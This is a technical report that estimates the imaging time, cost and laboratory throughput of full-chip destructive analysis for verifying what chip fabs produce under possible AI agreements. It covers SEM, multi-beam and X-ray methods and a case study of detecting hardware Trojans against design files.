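# Cost, turnaround and laboratory capacity of full-chip destructive analysis for fab verification

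## What full-chip destructive analysis involves and how its cost is measured

Full-chip destructive analysis is a laboratory method for finding out what a finished computer chip contains. Technicians strip the chip one layer at a time, which destroys it, and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. They use the images to work out the circuit or check it against its intended design. Companies use the method to study competitors' products and support patent claims, and security researchers use it to look for counterfeits and malicious changes to a circuit.

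Destructive analysis might also help verify international agreements on AI. Many proposed agreements would limit or track the specialised chips that AI developers need, so the parties would want to know what a chip factory, or fab, makes. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight such proposals and found fab inspections in three. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors may have to confirm that a few randomly chosen chips implement the intended design. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, proposes independent teardowns as one way to check whether new chips are becoming more capable than an agreement permits.

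A fab declares what it made, inspectors take some of the chips, and a laboratory has to determine whether they match the declaration. Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues (2019), in *Hardware Reverse Engineering*, hold that such work always succeeds with enough resources, which leaves the question of how much time and money it takes. They describe measuring that effort as an unsolved problem.

### Dies, layers, nodes and netlists

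A fab builds many copies of a circuit on a silicon wafer and then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. A large AI die is about 800 mm², close to the largest area that one lithography exposure can print.

The circuit in a die is a stack of layers. The transistors are at the bottom, in the silicon, with their gates just above it. Above them are several levels of metal wiring, separated by insulator and connected by small vertical plugs called vias. Courbon (2019), in *Practical Partial Hardware Reverse Engineering Analysis*, lists seven or more metal layers for a typical 45 nm device, each about 0.2 to 0.9 µm thick, on a silicon base of 650 to 850 µm. The circuit is therefore only a few micrometres deep, but the die may be centimetres wide.

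A node is the name of a manufacturing generation, such as 28 nm or 10 nm. The number once corresponded to the width of a transistor gate, but at recent nodes it is only a label. Newer nodes still have finer features, which need sharper images.

A netlist lists a circuit's components and the connections between them, but not their positions. Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, describe how design software places the components and routes the wires to turn a netlist into a layout, which the fab receives as a GDSII file. A laboratory that takes a die apart works in reverse, recovering the layout from the chip and then the netlist from the layout.

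### From package to netlist

*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers from two decades of hardware reverse engineering and divides netlist recovery into five stages: sample preparation, imaging, stitching and stacking, circuit element recognition, and netlist extraction. Sample preparation includes several distinct tasks, which strongly affect how many dies the analysis uses up.

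Removing the package is the cheap part of the analysis, since it takes little more than some of a technician's time. Most packages are plastic, which acid dissolves. A package that holds several dies under one metal lid may need milling. Courbon heated a device on a hot plate for a few minutes and prised the die off with a sharp knife.

The test cross-section usually comes next, and it destroys one die. The laboratory cuts through the die and polishes the exposed face to show the material and thickness of every layer. *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering* (Torrance and James, 2009) describes how the commercial laboratory Chipworks did this. One example is a 65 nm phone chip with seven metal levels between 0.15 and 1.4 µm thick and some insulating films as thin as 47 nm. Technicians use measurements like these to choose a removal recipe, and Torrance and James reported that a modern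 laboratory has over a hundred recipes.

Delayering then removes the layers with wet chemicals, polishing, plasma or an ion beam. The technician has to stop at the right depth across the whole die, because uneven removal leaves residue in one place and removes part of the next layer in another. Fyrbiak and colleagues note that a single scratch from dust can ruin a sample. *Hardware Trust and Assurance through Reverse Engineering*, by Botero, Wilson and colleagues, gives preparation times for a tiny 130 nm die of 0.56 mm². Two metal layers took 232 and 199 minutes, the gate level took 26 and the transistor areas below it took 42, for a total of a little over eight hours.

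The number of dies consumed by delayering depends on the method. Torrance and James prepare a separate die for each metal layer and one more for the gate level. A chip with 12 metal layers therefore requires 13 dies, or 14 with the cross-section, not counting any lost to accidents. Other laboratories alternate removal and imaging on the same die, which saves samples but leaves no way to redo a damaged layer. When a laboratory assembles a picture of the product from 13 dies, it must assume that all 13 are alike. If one die departed from the declared design, the laboratory would notice only if the departure was in the layer imaged from that die.

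Imaging mostly takes instrument time. An optical microscope was good enough for chips down to the 0.25 µm generation, but anything finer needs a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which builds an image by moving an electron beam across the surface point by point. Its field of view is small, so it records a layer as a grid of overlapping tiles, often overnight and unattended. The time depends on the number of pixels and how long the beam stays on each one (the dwell time). Botero and colleagues list settings that take from nine seconds to more than 30 days for one layer of a 2.25 mm² die. They put SEM rental at around €100 an hour. Multi-beam SEMs, which scan with many beams at once, are much faster but several times more expensive.

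Courbon's experiment gives a rough idea of the time and money a light version of this analysis takes. The chip measured 9.3 by 10.4 mm and was made in a 45 nm process. Preparation took less than 40 minutes and a few dollars of materials, because acid stripped the chip down to the transistor areas in one step. The SEM then imaged that single layer in 8.5 hours as about 4,500 tiles, which would cost roughly €850 at the rental rate above. Each pixel covered about 65 nm, which is fine enough to tell many kinds of logic cell apart by their outlines, but the acid had removed the wiring between them.

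After imaging, software joins the tiles of each layer into a mosaic and stacks the mosaics so that every via lines up with the right wires above and below. This takes computing and storage, plus some expert time to correct errors, since long runs of near-identical wiring are hard for the software to align. The images of Courbon's single layer took up 22.7 gigabytes, and halving the pixel width would quadruple that.

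Expert time starts to mount during recognition, when software has to label every wire, via and transistor in the mosaics. Digital circuits make this easier because they consist largely of standard cells, small ready-made building blocks that recur thousands or millions of times. An analyst works out each type of cell once, and the software finds the copies. But a recognition program trained on one chip does poorly on the next, where shapes, materials and image contrast differ, so a new node requires new labelling and tuning. Karadağ and colleagues regard some manual correction as unavoidable.

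A program traces the connections through the labelled layers and writes out the netlist. Automatic checks catch some of the remaining errors by looking for impossible circuits, such as a wire that ends nowhere or two outputs shorted together. The next step is to interpret the netlist by grouping gates into registers and arithmetic units, and eventually to say what the circuit does. Torrance and James reserve the task of organising the schematics for very experienced analysts. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) describes the interpretation phase as exploratory, with no fixed sequence of steps, which also makes it hard to schedule.

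CRESS is a scoring system for attacks that depend on reverse engineering, and it includes something close to a step-by-step scale of difficulty. Hepp and colleagues used 19 expert interviews to give each intermediate result a value between 0 and 1, where a low value means, roughly, that an attack needing that result is less of a threat. The values fall from 0.91 for a bare die to 0.62 for unstitched images, 0.42 for an aligned stack, 0.34 for a netlist and 0.07 for a complete understanding of the circuit's function. This order fits the workflow well, but the values are averaged opinions about the severity of attacks and cannot be converted into hours or euros.

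Published research has applied the workflow mainly to old and small chips. Karadağ and colleagues chart the node for 40 papers, most of which studied chips between 180 and 28 nm, nodes that fabs introduced from 1999 to 2010. Four papers deal with FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors that arrived around 2012, and none with the gate-all-around transistors that followed around 2022. Another 39 papers do not disclose a node. The survey does not chart die areas, but a large AI die has more than 350 times the area of the larger of the two 130 nm examples above.

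Open research probably understates what is possible. Chipworks was already extracting circuits from 45 nm chips in 2009, when that node was close to the leading edge. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) reports delayering across whole chips at a much newer node.

### Three depths of analysis

Laboratories sell and publish quite different kinds of work as reverse engineering, so a time or a price means little unless the reader knows which kind it refers to.

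Process analysis measures small parts of a die to learn how a fab made it and at which node. The evidence comes mainly from cross-sections, high-magnification images and chemical measurements. A laboratory with a database of known processes can often identify the specific technology as well. Process analysis needs few dies and no imaging of whole layers. It can show that a fab used a more advanced process than it declared, but it reveals almost nothing about the circuit.

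Design-file comparison checks images of a die against the layout file the fab was supposed to use. *Verification of physical designs using an integrated reverse engineering flow* (2020) presents this use of reverse engineering as a defence against malicious changes at distant manufacturing sites. Comparing the whole die takes the same delayering, imaging and alignment as a full extraction, but it avoids most of the interpretation because analysts can concentrate on the places where the images and the file differ.

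The saving depends on having a design file that can be trusted. A perfect match shows only that the fab followed the design, so somebody still has to check the design for forbidden features. The microscope can also miss some changes. Hepp and colleagues discuss a known attack that alters only the doping of the silicon, the trace impurities that make transistors work, and state that an SEM cannot detect it.

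Full-chip extraction recovers the layout and netlist of an entire die from images of all its layers, without help from the designer. It is the deepest of the three and the only one that would work against an uncooperative fab whose circuit is unknown, but it is also the slowest. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) covered only a small region of a processor, and estimated that acquiring and processing the whole layout would have taken several months.

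### Turnaround, throughput and tool-days

A laboratory's turnaround is the time from a sample's arrival to the finished report, and its throughput is the number of dies it completes in a year. A tool-day is one instrument working for one day. It is the most useful unit for comparing jobs because it does not depend on how many instruments a laboratory owns. At €100 an hour, a tool-day on an ordinary SEM costs €2,400 if the machine runs around the clock. Wages and sample-preparation equipment cost extra.

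People often confuse turnaround with throughput, and the two can move quite independently. In a laboratory with a steady flow of work, a simple relation (queueing theorists call it Little's law) connects them:

jobs in progress = throughput × turnaround

In an example with invented round numbers, a laboratory has four SEMs, each available 300 days a year, for a total of 1,200 tool-days. If each die needs 30 tool-days of imaging, the laboratory can finish 40 dies a year. If each report takes 75 working days, or a quarter of the working year, then 40 × ¼ = 10 dies are in progress at any moment, with four being imaged and six in preparation, in analysis or waiting. A laboratory with the same turnaround that handled one die at a time would finish four a year.

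If the first laboratory spreads the layers of each die over all four SEMs, imaging takes 7.5 days instead of 30 and the report arrives sooner, after about 52 working days. The job still uses 30 tool-days, so the laboratory still finishes 40 dies a year. To finish more, it would need more microscopes, faster ones, or a shallower analysis.

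## Imaging time for one square millimetre and for a large AI die

An SEM records one pixel at a time, so the area of a layer, the pixel size and the dwell time are enough for a first estimate of how long the layer takes:

imaging time = (area ÷ pixel area) × dwell time × (1 + overlap) + (number of tiles × time per stage move)

Overlap is the area that the microscope scans twice. Neighbouring tiles need to share some features at their edges so that the software can join them. The stage, the motorised platform that carries the sample, has to move to each new tile and stop vibrating before the beam starts again.

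Pixel size matters most, since halving the width quadruples the time.

### One square millimetre

In February 2021, Kimura and colleagues published a worked example comparing two 1 mm² chips, one made at 130 nm and the other at 14 nm. For the finest layer of the 14 nm chip, they assume pixels 1 nm wide and a dwell time of 2 µs. They calculate that imaging this one layer would take a little over 29 days and produce 1.25 terabytes of data, at one byte per pixel.

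The figures are consistent once overlap is included. At one nanometre per pixel, a square millimetre contains 10¹² pixels, which take two million seconds, or 23 days, to image at 2 µs each. At one byte per pixel, 1.25 terabytes is 1.25 × 10¹² pixels, 25% more than the area contains, which raises the time to 29 days. Tiles that overlap their neighbours by about a tenth of their width would account for the extra pixels.

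Stage movement adds little to the imaging time. *SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software that traces the wires in chip images, describes SEM images of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels as typical. At 1 nm per pixel, such an image covers a tile 10 µm wide and takes the beam 200 seconds to scan. The square millimetre needs about 12,500 of these tiles, and a pause of 1.5 seconds after each would add about five hours to the 29 days.

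For the 130 nm chip, Kimura and colleagues give about 8 hours and 4.9 gigabytes with 25 nm pixels and the same dwell time. Imaging at those settings would take 53 minutes and produce 1.6 gigabytes, or slightly more with overlap. Their two figures are also inconsistent with each other, since 8 hours at 2 µs per pixel would produce more than 14 gigabytes. The example therefore overstates the imaging time for the older chip and understates the gap between the two nodes.

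At the rental rate of €2,400 per tool-day, imaging the 14 nm layer costs about €70,000 per square millimetre. Kimura and colleagues chose 1 nm pixels because software cannot separate neighbouring features if too few pixels cover them, and they note that this size is at the limit of the best SEMs. Pixels this small may not be necessary. DiBattista and colleagues could make out individual features in the lowest wiring level of a real 10 nm chip with a multi-beam SEM, which normally works with larger pixels.

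### How far the settings move the result

The scan times that Botero and colleagues list for a 2.25 mm² die vary widely because they depend on the settings the operator chooses. In *Trojan Scanner*, Asadi presents a University of Florida table that breaks down a similar range, starting at one second, for a 130 nm die of the same size (1.5 mm on each side).

The one-second scan is useless for reading a circuit because it covers the die in a single frame of 512 by 512 pixels. Each pixel is about 3 µm wide, more than 20 times the dimension the node is named after. A fairer baseline is tiles 100 µm wide with 2,048 pixels on a side, or 49 nm per pixel. At 1 µs per pixel, the die takes 22.5 minutes. Increasing the dwell time to 100 µs raises that to 29.6 hours. Shrinking the tiles to 20 µm instead, for pixels just under 10 nm wide, raises it to 9 hours and 22 minutes. Both changes together give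 the figure of almost 31 days, about 2,000 times the baseline.

The table also shows that stage movement and other fixed delays start to matter when tiles are small. With tiles 20 µm wide and 512 pixels on a side, each pixel is 39 nm wide. This scan has about 1.6 times as many pixels as the 22.5-minute scan but takes more than four times as long. Each tile takes a full second, although the beam needs only about a quarter of a second to scan it.

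Operators accept longer dwell times because a short dwell collects few electrons and gives a grainy image. A stronger beam would help, but Michael, Nakakura and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Throughput SEM via Multi-Beam SEM* that electrons in a dense beam repel one another, which widens the spot and blurs the image. A strong beam can also alter the sample. Electron energy is limited too. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *E-Beam Inspection Proves Essential for Advanced Nodes*, insulating layers charge up under the beam and distort the image, and higher energies can damage delicate structures. Karadağ and colleagues found in their survey that some laboratories reduce noise by averaging several scans of the same tile, but each extra scan takes as long as the first.

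The tolerable noise level depends on the purpose of the analysis. Asadi's method compares the images with a trusted chip or layout, so it needs only enough detail to spot a difference. The operator scans as fast as possible and filters out the noise afterwards. An analyst recovering an unknown netlist has no such reference and needs cleaner images.

### One layer of a large AI die

A large AI die has 800 times the area of the 1 mm² example. At the same settings, one single-beam SEM would need about 63 years for a single layer and would produce a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of images. Using more microscopes would not change the total of about 23,000 tool-days, and rental would cost about €56 million.

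Pixels 2 nm wide cut the time by a factor of four, to 16 years, and pixels 4 nm wide cut it by a factor of 16, to four years. *Large Area Automated Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits* (Principe, Russell and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar estimate for still larger pixels, assuming a dwell time of 1.5 µs and leaving out overlap and stage movement. One layer of a 1 cm² die then takes 2.9 days with 24.4 nm pixels and 18 days with 10 nm pixels. Scaled to 800 mm², the 10 nm case takes 144 days per layer. That is manageable, but 10 nm pixels are probably too coarse for the finest layers of a recent chip.

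Principe and colleagues also suggest recording only a fraction of the pixels and using software to fill in the rest. They estimate that this technique, compressed sensing, could make imaging up to five times faster. Their example keeps 20% of the pixels in an image of a 14 nm Intel processor. The weakness for fab verification is that the software infers the missing pixels from the surrounding ones, and a small unauthorised change may not be predictable from them.

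### What multi-beam microscopes achieve

A multi-beam SEM avoids the trade-off between speed and noise because each beam needs only ordinary strength. The German company ZEISS sells the MultiSEM 706, which has 91 beams. Earlier versions had 61 or 91. *Morphomics via Next-generation Electron Microscopy* (2021) mentions an instrument with 196 beams, designed to detect different kinds of electrons.

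If 91 beams were exactly 91 times as fast as one, imaging a layer at 1 nm would take 254 days instead of 63 years. In real machines, each beam can scan much faster than the 2 µs per pixel assumed here, but delays between tiles cancel a large part of the gain.

The advertised peak rates exclude those delays. In the older models each beam could record up to 20 million pixels per second. That gives 1.2 billion pixels per second for 61 beams, the rate Michael and colleagues report, and 1.82 billion for 91 beams, the rate in *Enabling Connectomics with Multi-beam Scanning Electron Microscopy*, a talk by the product manager (Eberle, 2020). *Multi-Beam Scanning Electron Microscopy for High-Throughput Imaging in Connectomics Research* (Eberle and Zeidler, 2018) describes a run in which a 61-beam machine imaged a slice of mouse brain of about 3 mm² with 4 nm pixels in 20 minutes. The run produced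 290 gigabytes, or about 240 million pixels per second, a fifth of the peak. Both authors worked for the manufacturer, so the example is unlikely to understate the machine's usual speed.

Eberle and Zeidler explain that stage movement matters more in a multi-beam SEM than in a single-beam one. A single-beam SEM takes minutes to scan a large tile, so a short stage move adds little to the total time. With 61 beams, scanning a similar area takes a second or two, but the stage moves no faster. ZEISS's October 2021 specifications allow up to 1.5 seconds for the stage to settle. The 61-beam model took 1.3 seconds to image one field of view, so it could spend more time waiting for the stage than imaging. An operator also has to spend up to an hour a day on alignment and calibration.

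The newest model cuts the shortest dwell time to 12.5 nanoseconds, a quarter of the previous minimum. But its stated data rate has only about doubled, from 1.5 terabytes an hour for the older 91-beam version to just over 3. At one byte per pixel, 3 terabytes an hour is about 830 million pixels per second.

The table applies these rates to one layer of an 800 mm² die. All the figures include 25% overlap.

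| Pixel width | Data | One beam, 2 µs per pixel | 91 beams, 2 µs per pixel, perfect speed-up | 91 beams at 3 TB an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nm | 1,000 TB | 63 years | 254 days | 14 days |
| 2 nm | 250 TB | 16 years | 64 days | 3.5 days |
| 4 nm | 63 TB | 4 years | 16 days | 21 hours |

The 14 days in the first row are hypothetical, because the smallest pixel the older models offered was 2 nm. Their beams could resolve details of about 3.5 nm, so smaller pixels would have added data but little information. The row for 4 nm is closer to normal use. ZEISS states that the MultiSEM 706 images a square centimetre with 3.5 nm pixels in around three hours. At that rate, an 800 mm² die would take about 24 hours per layer, which agrees well with the table.

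Imaging would probably be slower on a real chip. One of the maker's sample images shows a polished circuit from TechInsights, a Canadian commercial chip-analysis company. The machine recorded a hexagon 132 µm across in 1.5 seconds. Covering 800 mm² takes about 71,000 such hexagons, or 29 hours of scanning alone. If the stage needed its full 1.5 seconds after each one, the layer would take two and a half days. At the rate measured for mouse brain, it would take nearly four days.

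Some users also choose dwell times much longer than the minimum. *A Convenient All-Cell Optical Imaging Method Compatible with Serial SEM*, a brain-mapping study, used the 61-beam model with 4 nm pixels and 0.8 µs per pixel. At that setting, a chip layer of 800 mm² would take nine or ten days, even without stage moves. Metal wiring may give better contrast than brain tissue. But Karadağ and colleagues report that laboratories prefer to image metal layers with backscattered electrons, which bounce back out of the sample and distinguish metal well from insulator. The MultiSEM instead detects secondary electrons, which the beam knocks loose near the surface.

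One to ten days per layer is a wide range, but it is far shorter than four years. This speed requires a machine that Principe and colleagues price in the seven figures and that cannot remove layers itself. The laboratory therefore has to move the die between the microscope and the delayering equipment, or use a separate die for each layer. The delayering also has to leave the surface flat to within half a micrometre over every 100 µm.

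### The whole stack

A chip's wires get wider and thicker from the bottom of the stack to the top. The lowest layers connect neighbouring transistors and have to be as fine as the transistors. The upper layers carry power and signals over long distances, where thick wires work better. An analyst can therefore image the lowest few layers with small pixels and the layers above with larger ones.

Imaging an 800 mm² die with 12 metal layers and a gate level would take 84 years with one beam at 2 µs per pixel, and would cost about €74 million in SEM rental. This assumes that the lowest four of the 13 layers need 2 nm pixels, the next four need 4 nm and the top five need 8 nm. The split is invented, but it follows the pattern of real chips. The four finest layers account for 63 of the 84 years, so adding or removing a coarse layer at the top makes almost no difference to the total.

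At 3 terabytes an hour, a multi-beam SEM would image the same stack in about 18 days. This estimate is a little low because larger pixels do not widen the machine's field of view. Even with the widest field of the older 91-beam model, the stage has to stop about 45,000 times per layer, which takes 19 hours at 1.5 seconds a stop. Allowing a full day for each of the top five layers brings the total to about 22 tool-days.

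If 4 nm pixels were good enough everywhere, imaging the whole stack would take about two weeks at the maker's figure of a day per layer. With the slower settings of the brain-mapping study, it would take about four months. Kimura and colleagues include the via levels and the doped regions of the silicon among the layers to be imaged. Scanning every via level separately would nearly double these times. The estimates exclude delayering and repeat scans of damaged areas.

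The stack in the example fills about 1.3 petabytes. Gehrmann and colleagues describe hundreds of gigabytes as common for the chips that researchers take apart today, so a large AI die would produce several thousand times as much data. Eberle and Zeidler suggest storing the outlines of the features instead of the pixels, which they expect to shrink the data by a factor of 100 to 1,000, to between 1 and 13 terabytes for this die. Inspectors would have a reason to keep the raw images of any suspicious-looking area, since the fab could dispute an outline that software had drawn.

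### X-ray ptychography

X-rays pass through a whole stack of layers, so in principle they could replace both delayering and electron imaging. The most precise method is ptychography. A narrow, very regular X-ray beam illuminates the chip in a series of small, overlapping spots, and a detector behind the chip records the pattern of scattered X-rays from each one. Software, rather than a lens, forms the image by computing which structure would have produced all the patterns. The overlaps provide enough redundancy to find a consistent answer.

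A single scan shows all of a chip's layers superimposed. *State-of-the-Art High-Resolution 3D X-Ray Microscopy* (Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and Raabe, 2021) describes an early example from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, in which researchers imaged a 500 by 290 µm area of a 110 nm chip in 70 minutes. They recorded almost 12,000 scattering patterns and achieved a resolution of 40 nm. The design file helped the researchers identify parts of the circuit, but they could not examine the layers individually. To separate the layers, software must combine scans from many angles into a three-dimensional image.

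In 2024 a team at the same institute reached a record resolution of 4 nm in such an image of a commercial 7 nm chip. Part of the improvement came from replacing each long exposure with a burst of short ones, which let the team correct for slight beam wobble. According to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), the data took 40 hours to collect. The method recorded 14,000 resolution elements (the smallest cubes the image can distinguish) per second. At that rate, 40 hours cover about 130 cubic micrometres, equivalent to a cube with sides of 5 µm.

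A full square millimetre is a much larger job. If the circuit is 5 µm deep, the volume contains 7.8 × 10¹³ cubes with sides of 4 nm:

7.8 × 10¹³ ÷ 14,000 per second = 5.6 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 177 years

Imaging an 800 mm² die with X-rays would take more than 140,000 years. This is much slower than an SEM partly because X-ray imaging has to resolve the full depth. At 4 nm per slice, a depth of 5 µm requires 1,250 slices, while an SEM needs only one image for each of about 13 layers. A single-beam SEM also records 500,000 pixels per second at a dwell time of 2 µs.

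Coarser resolution saves even more time than it does with an SEM, because the number of cubes falls with the third power of their width. Holler and colleagues describe a variant called laminography, in which the chip lies at an angle to the beam and turns on a tilted axis. The chip can stay whole, whereas ordinary tomography requires a tiny sample cut from it, and the operator can zoom in on any part. In the first demonstration, a region 40 µm across took about two days at a resolution of 18.9 nm. A square millimetre contains about 800 such regions, so at that rate it would take a little over four years, and a large AI die would take about 3,500 years.

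Both estimates depend on the brightness of the X-ray source. The Swiss results came from a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Its operators planned to complete an upgrade in 2025, which Holler and colleagues expected to increase the usable X-rays by a factor of about 40. Physics Today reported that the 40-hour scan could then, in theory, take one hour. Imaging the square millimetre at 4 nm would take more than four years instead of 177.

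Holler and colleagues thought that further improvements to the equipment could raise the total gain to as much as 10,000. Levi (2020), in *Chip Scan*, a talk about a joint project with the Swiss institute, estimated that a gain of that size would make it possible to scan a square millimetre at 50 nm in 30 hours, or the original 40 µm region at 2 nm in the same time as before. At the first rate, an 800 mm² die would still take 2.7 years, and the resolution would be too coarse for the lower layers of a modern chip. In the second case, a 10,000-fold gain in brightness would improve resolution only about ninefold.

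Recent work has not solved the speed problem. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that X-ray methods at this resolution are too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They propose using the flat, layered structure of chips so that a scan does not have to treat every direction alike. This would reduce both scanning time and radiation damage, but they give no figure for the gain. *BeST* (2026) introduces a new method for reconstructing the three-dimensional image and tests it on one region of a commercial 40 nm microcontroller, using 2,116 beam positions. The method improves the mathematics of reconstruction, but the region scanned is still a small part of the chip.

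Few laboratories have a synchrotron, and instruments that fit in an ordinary laboratory are less precise. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) says most commercial X-ray scanners have resolutions of 300 nm to 1 µm. It reports that a new detector made scans much faster on an experimental instrument, which had previously taken about 240 hours to scan the same region of a chip. But it says electron microscopy is the method currently used when chip inspection needs the highest resolution.

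X-rays could still have a narrower use in fab verification. If a comparison with the design file raised doubts about one spot, a laboratory could take another, intact die and scan a few tens of micrometres around the same spot within days. The scan would show all the layers there in a single sample, with no risk that delayering had caused any anomaly.

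## Four small chips checked against their design files

Most of the imaging times above are calculations. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports measured times for four chips that the researchers compared with their design files. The team was from Ruhr University Bochum, the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and partner institutions, including Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office. They wanted to know how efficiently a laboratory could find hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a circuit, that a fab might have inserted.

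### A test with 40 hidden changes

The chips came from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm nodes. Moos had designed them during doctoral research at Bochum, so the team had both the chips and the design files. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains that Moos altered the files because nobody could alter the finished chips, and that colleagues then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were. Changing either the file or the chip produces the same mismatch between them.

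Each file contained ten changes, each swapping one cell for another of the same size. The record of the public dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, lists the changed cells as six standard cells and four filler cells per chip. Filler cells occupy the gaps between working cells and do nothing. In four places, then, each file showed filler where the chip had a working cell, as if the fab had added logic. In total, the team had to find 40 changes among 3.41 million cells.

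The laboratory milled away most of the material on the back of each chip, then etched off the remaining silicon with choline hydroxide. This exposed the underside of the lowest layer, where the cells are. An SEM then imaged this layer in overlapping tiles, 4,225 of them for the 65 nm chip.

The comparison software reads the position and type of every cell from the design file, aligns the file with the stitched image and cuts out a small picture of each cell. Filler cells have no vias, which appear as bright dots, so the software checks for these dots wherever the file specifies filler. It compares each working cell with a reference picture of the same type and flags those that match poorly.

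| Node | Area | Cells | Imaging | Computing | Changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.089 mm² | 453,850 | 34 hours | 2 hours | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 1.848 mm² | 571,060 | 23 hours | 3 hours | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 1.052 mm² | 917,819 | 53 hours | 5 hours | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 0.962 mm² | 1,467,851 | 36 hours | 4 hours | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 added cells. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip.

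The hours in the table are approximate and cover only the microscope and the software, not sample preparation or setting up the comparison. Under the instructions for emsec's *ChipSuite*, the software released by the Bochum group, the operator marks the edges of the chip, checks the alignment on about every fifth tile, corrects it by hand and then adjusts the detection thresholds. The instructions advise against fine-tuning for more than a day. Each chip therefore needed one or two days of imaging, a few hours of computing and perhaps a day or two of an expert's time.

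### Why the comparison was quick

Because the team imaged only the lowest layer, they didn't have to delayer the metal, which can ruin a sample in many ways. This also saved microscope time, although just one of the finest layers takes about a fifth of the imaging time in the earlier 13-layer example.

The drawback is that the images don't show the wiring, so a fab could connect the same cells differently and the images would still match the design file. To rule that out, a laboratory would have to delayer and image the metal as well.

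The design file saved expert time. Someone recovering a netlist has to trace every wire with very few errors, because a single false connection changes the recovered circuit. Gehrmann and colleagues note that neighbouring wires can appear to touch when an image is noisy or distorted. When a chip is compared with its design file, a misread cell usually causes one false alarm. The software also needs only to check whether a cell looks like others with the same label, without working out what the cell does.

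Researchers at the University of Florida had already used both shortcuts in Trojan Scanner, the method in Asadi's lecture. *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection* (Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, 2018) reports that Trojan Scanner needs one chip and hours of processing, while full reverse engineering needs 50 to 100 chips and takes months. Many of those chips are lost while technicians work out how to remove the layers, so a laboratory that already had a working recipe would presumably need far fewer.

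The Florida team thinned a smart-card chip measuring 1.5 by 1.5 mm until 1 to 2 µm of silicon remained, and imaged it through the back. With tiles 100 µm wide, scanning the whole die took between 52 minutes and 10 hours 45 minutes across the dwell times they tested. These times support the claim of "hours", at least for a tiny die at an old node. The detection results are weaker evidence than Bochum's. The team had no design file, so it used a high-quality image of the chip as its reference and edited the changes into other images by hand. This avoids some of the difficulties of a real comparison, such as aligning a photograph with a drawing.

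Vashistha and colleagues also point out that a fab may adjust a customer's layout to raise its yield, by rerouting wires, adding or removing contacts, and sometimes moving or resizing cells. Inspectors who compared the chip with the customer's original file would get a false alarm for each of these changes. They would need the fab's final version and a way to check that nobody had hidden a forbidden change in it.

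### The same rate on a large AI die

The 28 nm chip took 36 hours for 0.962 mm², or about 37.4 hours per square millimetre. At that rate, one layer of a large AI die would take:

800 mm² × 37.4 hours per mm² ≈ 29,900 hours ≈ 3.4 years

This is about 1,250 tool-days on one SEM, or €3 million at the rental rate used earlier. The time is close to the four years that the imaging-time formula gave for 4 nm pixels and a 2 µs dwell time. The Bochum settings were probably similar, since the unpacked dataset is about 300 gigabytes and, at one byte per pixel, 146 hours of imaging works out to roughly 1.6 µs per pixel.

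The estimate assumes that the microscope runs day and night and never has to repeat a tile. It also assumes that technicians can expose 800 mm² as evenly and cleanly as they exposed 1 mm², which would be much harder. However, the areas in the table cover only the part of each chip that the team checked, and the picture of the 65 nm chip extends beyond it. If the microscope spent some of its time on the surroundings, the true rate was faster.

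Imaging took about 16 hours per square millimetre at 90 nm, 12 at 65 nm, 50 at 40 nm and 37 at 28 nm, so the time did not rise steadily from older to newer nodes. The 40 nm chip took longer per square millimetre than the 28 nm chip despite its larger features, so the operators' settings clearly affected the imaging time. At the 40 nm rate, the large die would take 4.6 years to image. A slower scan of the 28 nm chip might have produced cleaner images and fewer misses.

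Chips at nodes newer than 28 nm would take longer to image at the same quality because their cells are smaller. If the pixels had to be half as wide, the 3.4 years would become almost 14. A multi-beam SEM could reduce either figure to days or weeks, but the laboratory would then have to deal with the alarms much faster.

### The burden of false alarms

The software raised 360 false alarms on the 28 nm chip, 17 over filler cells and 343 over working cells. That is one for every 4,077 cells, a rate that sounds low until it is applied to a large chip:

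360 ÷ 1,467,851 × 1 billion ≈ 245,000 false alarms per billion cells

An 800 mm² die packed as densely as the 28 nm chip would have 1.2 billion cells and produce about 300,000 false alarms. If an analyst dismissed one every ten seconds, the review would take 830 hours, or 21 working weeks of 40 hours. At a minute each, it would take 5,000 hours, or well over two years of full-time work. Even the longer review might be acceptable alongside 3.4 years of imaging. But if a multi-beam SEM imaged the layer in a few days, the review would be the slowest step unless many analysts shared it.

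The three older, larger chips did better. The university's announcement mentions 500 false alarms on them, but the researchers' own results show 157 on those three and 517 on all four. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, said in an interview with the trade fair COMPAMED that analysts could quickly sort out the false alarms on the three chips by hand, which is believable for a few dozen alarms, or even 157.

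Dust or debris affected 161 cells across the four chips and caused some of the alarms. Even if every one of those cells set off an alarm, more than two thirds of the alarms had other causes. One was image noise, which the small features of the 28 nm chip made worse. Dirt is more of a problem on a newer chip because the same speck covers more cells. On the 28 nm chip, a single hair or speck could hide a whole row.

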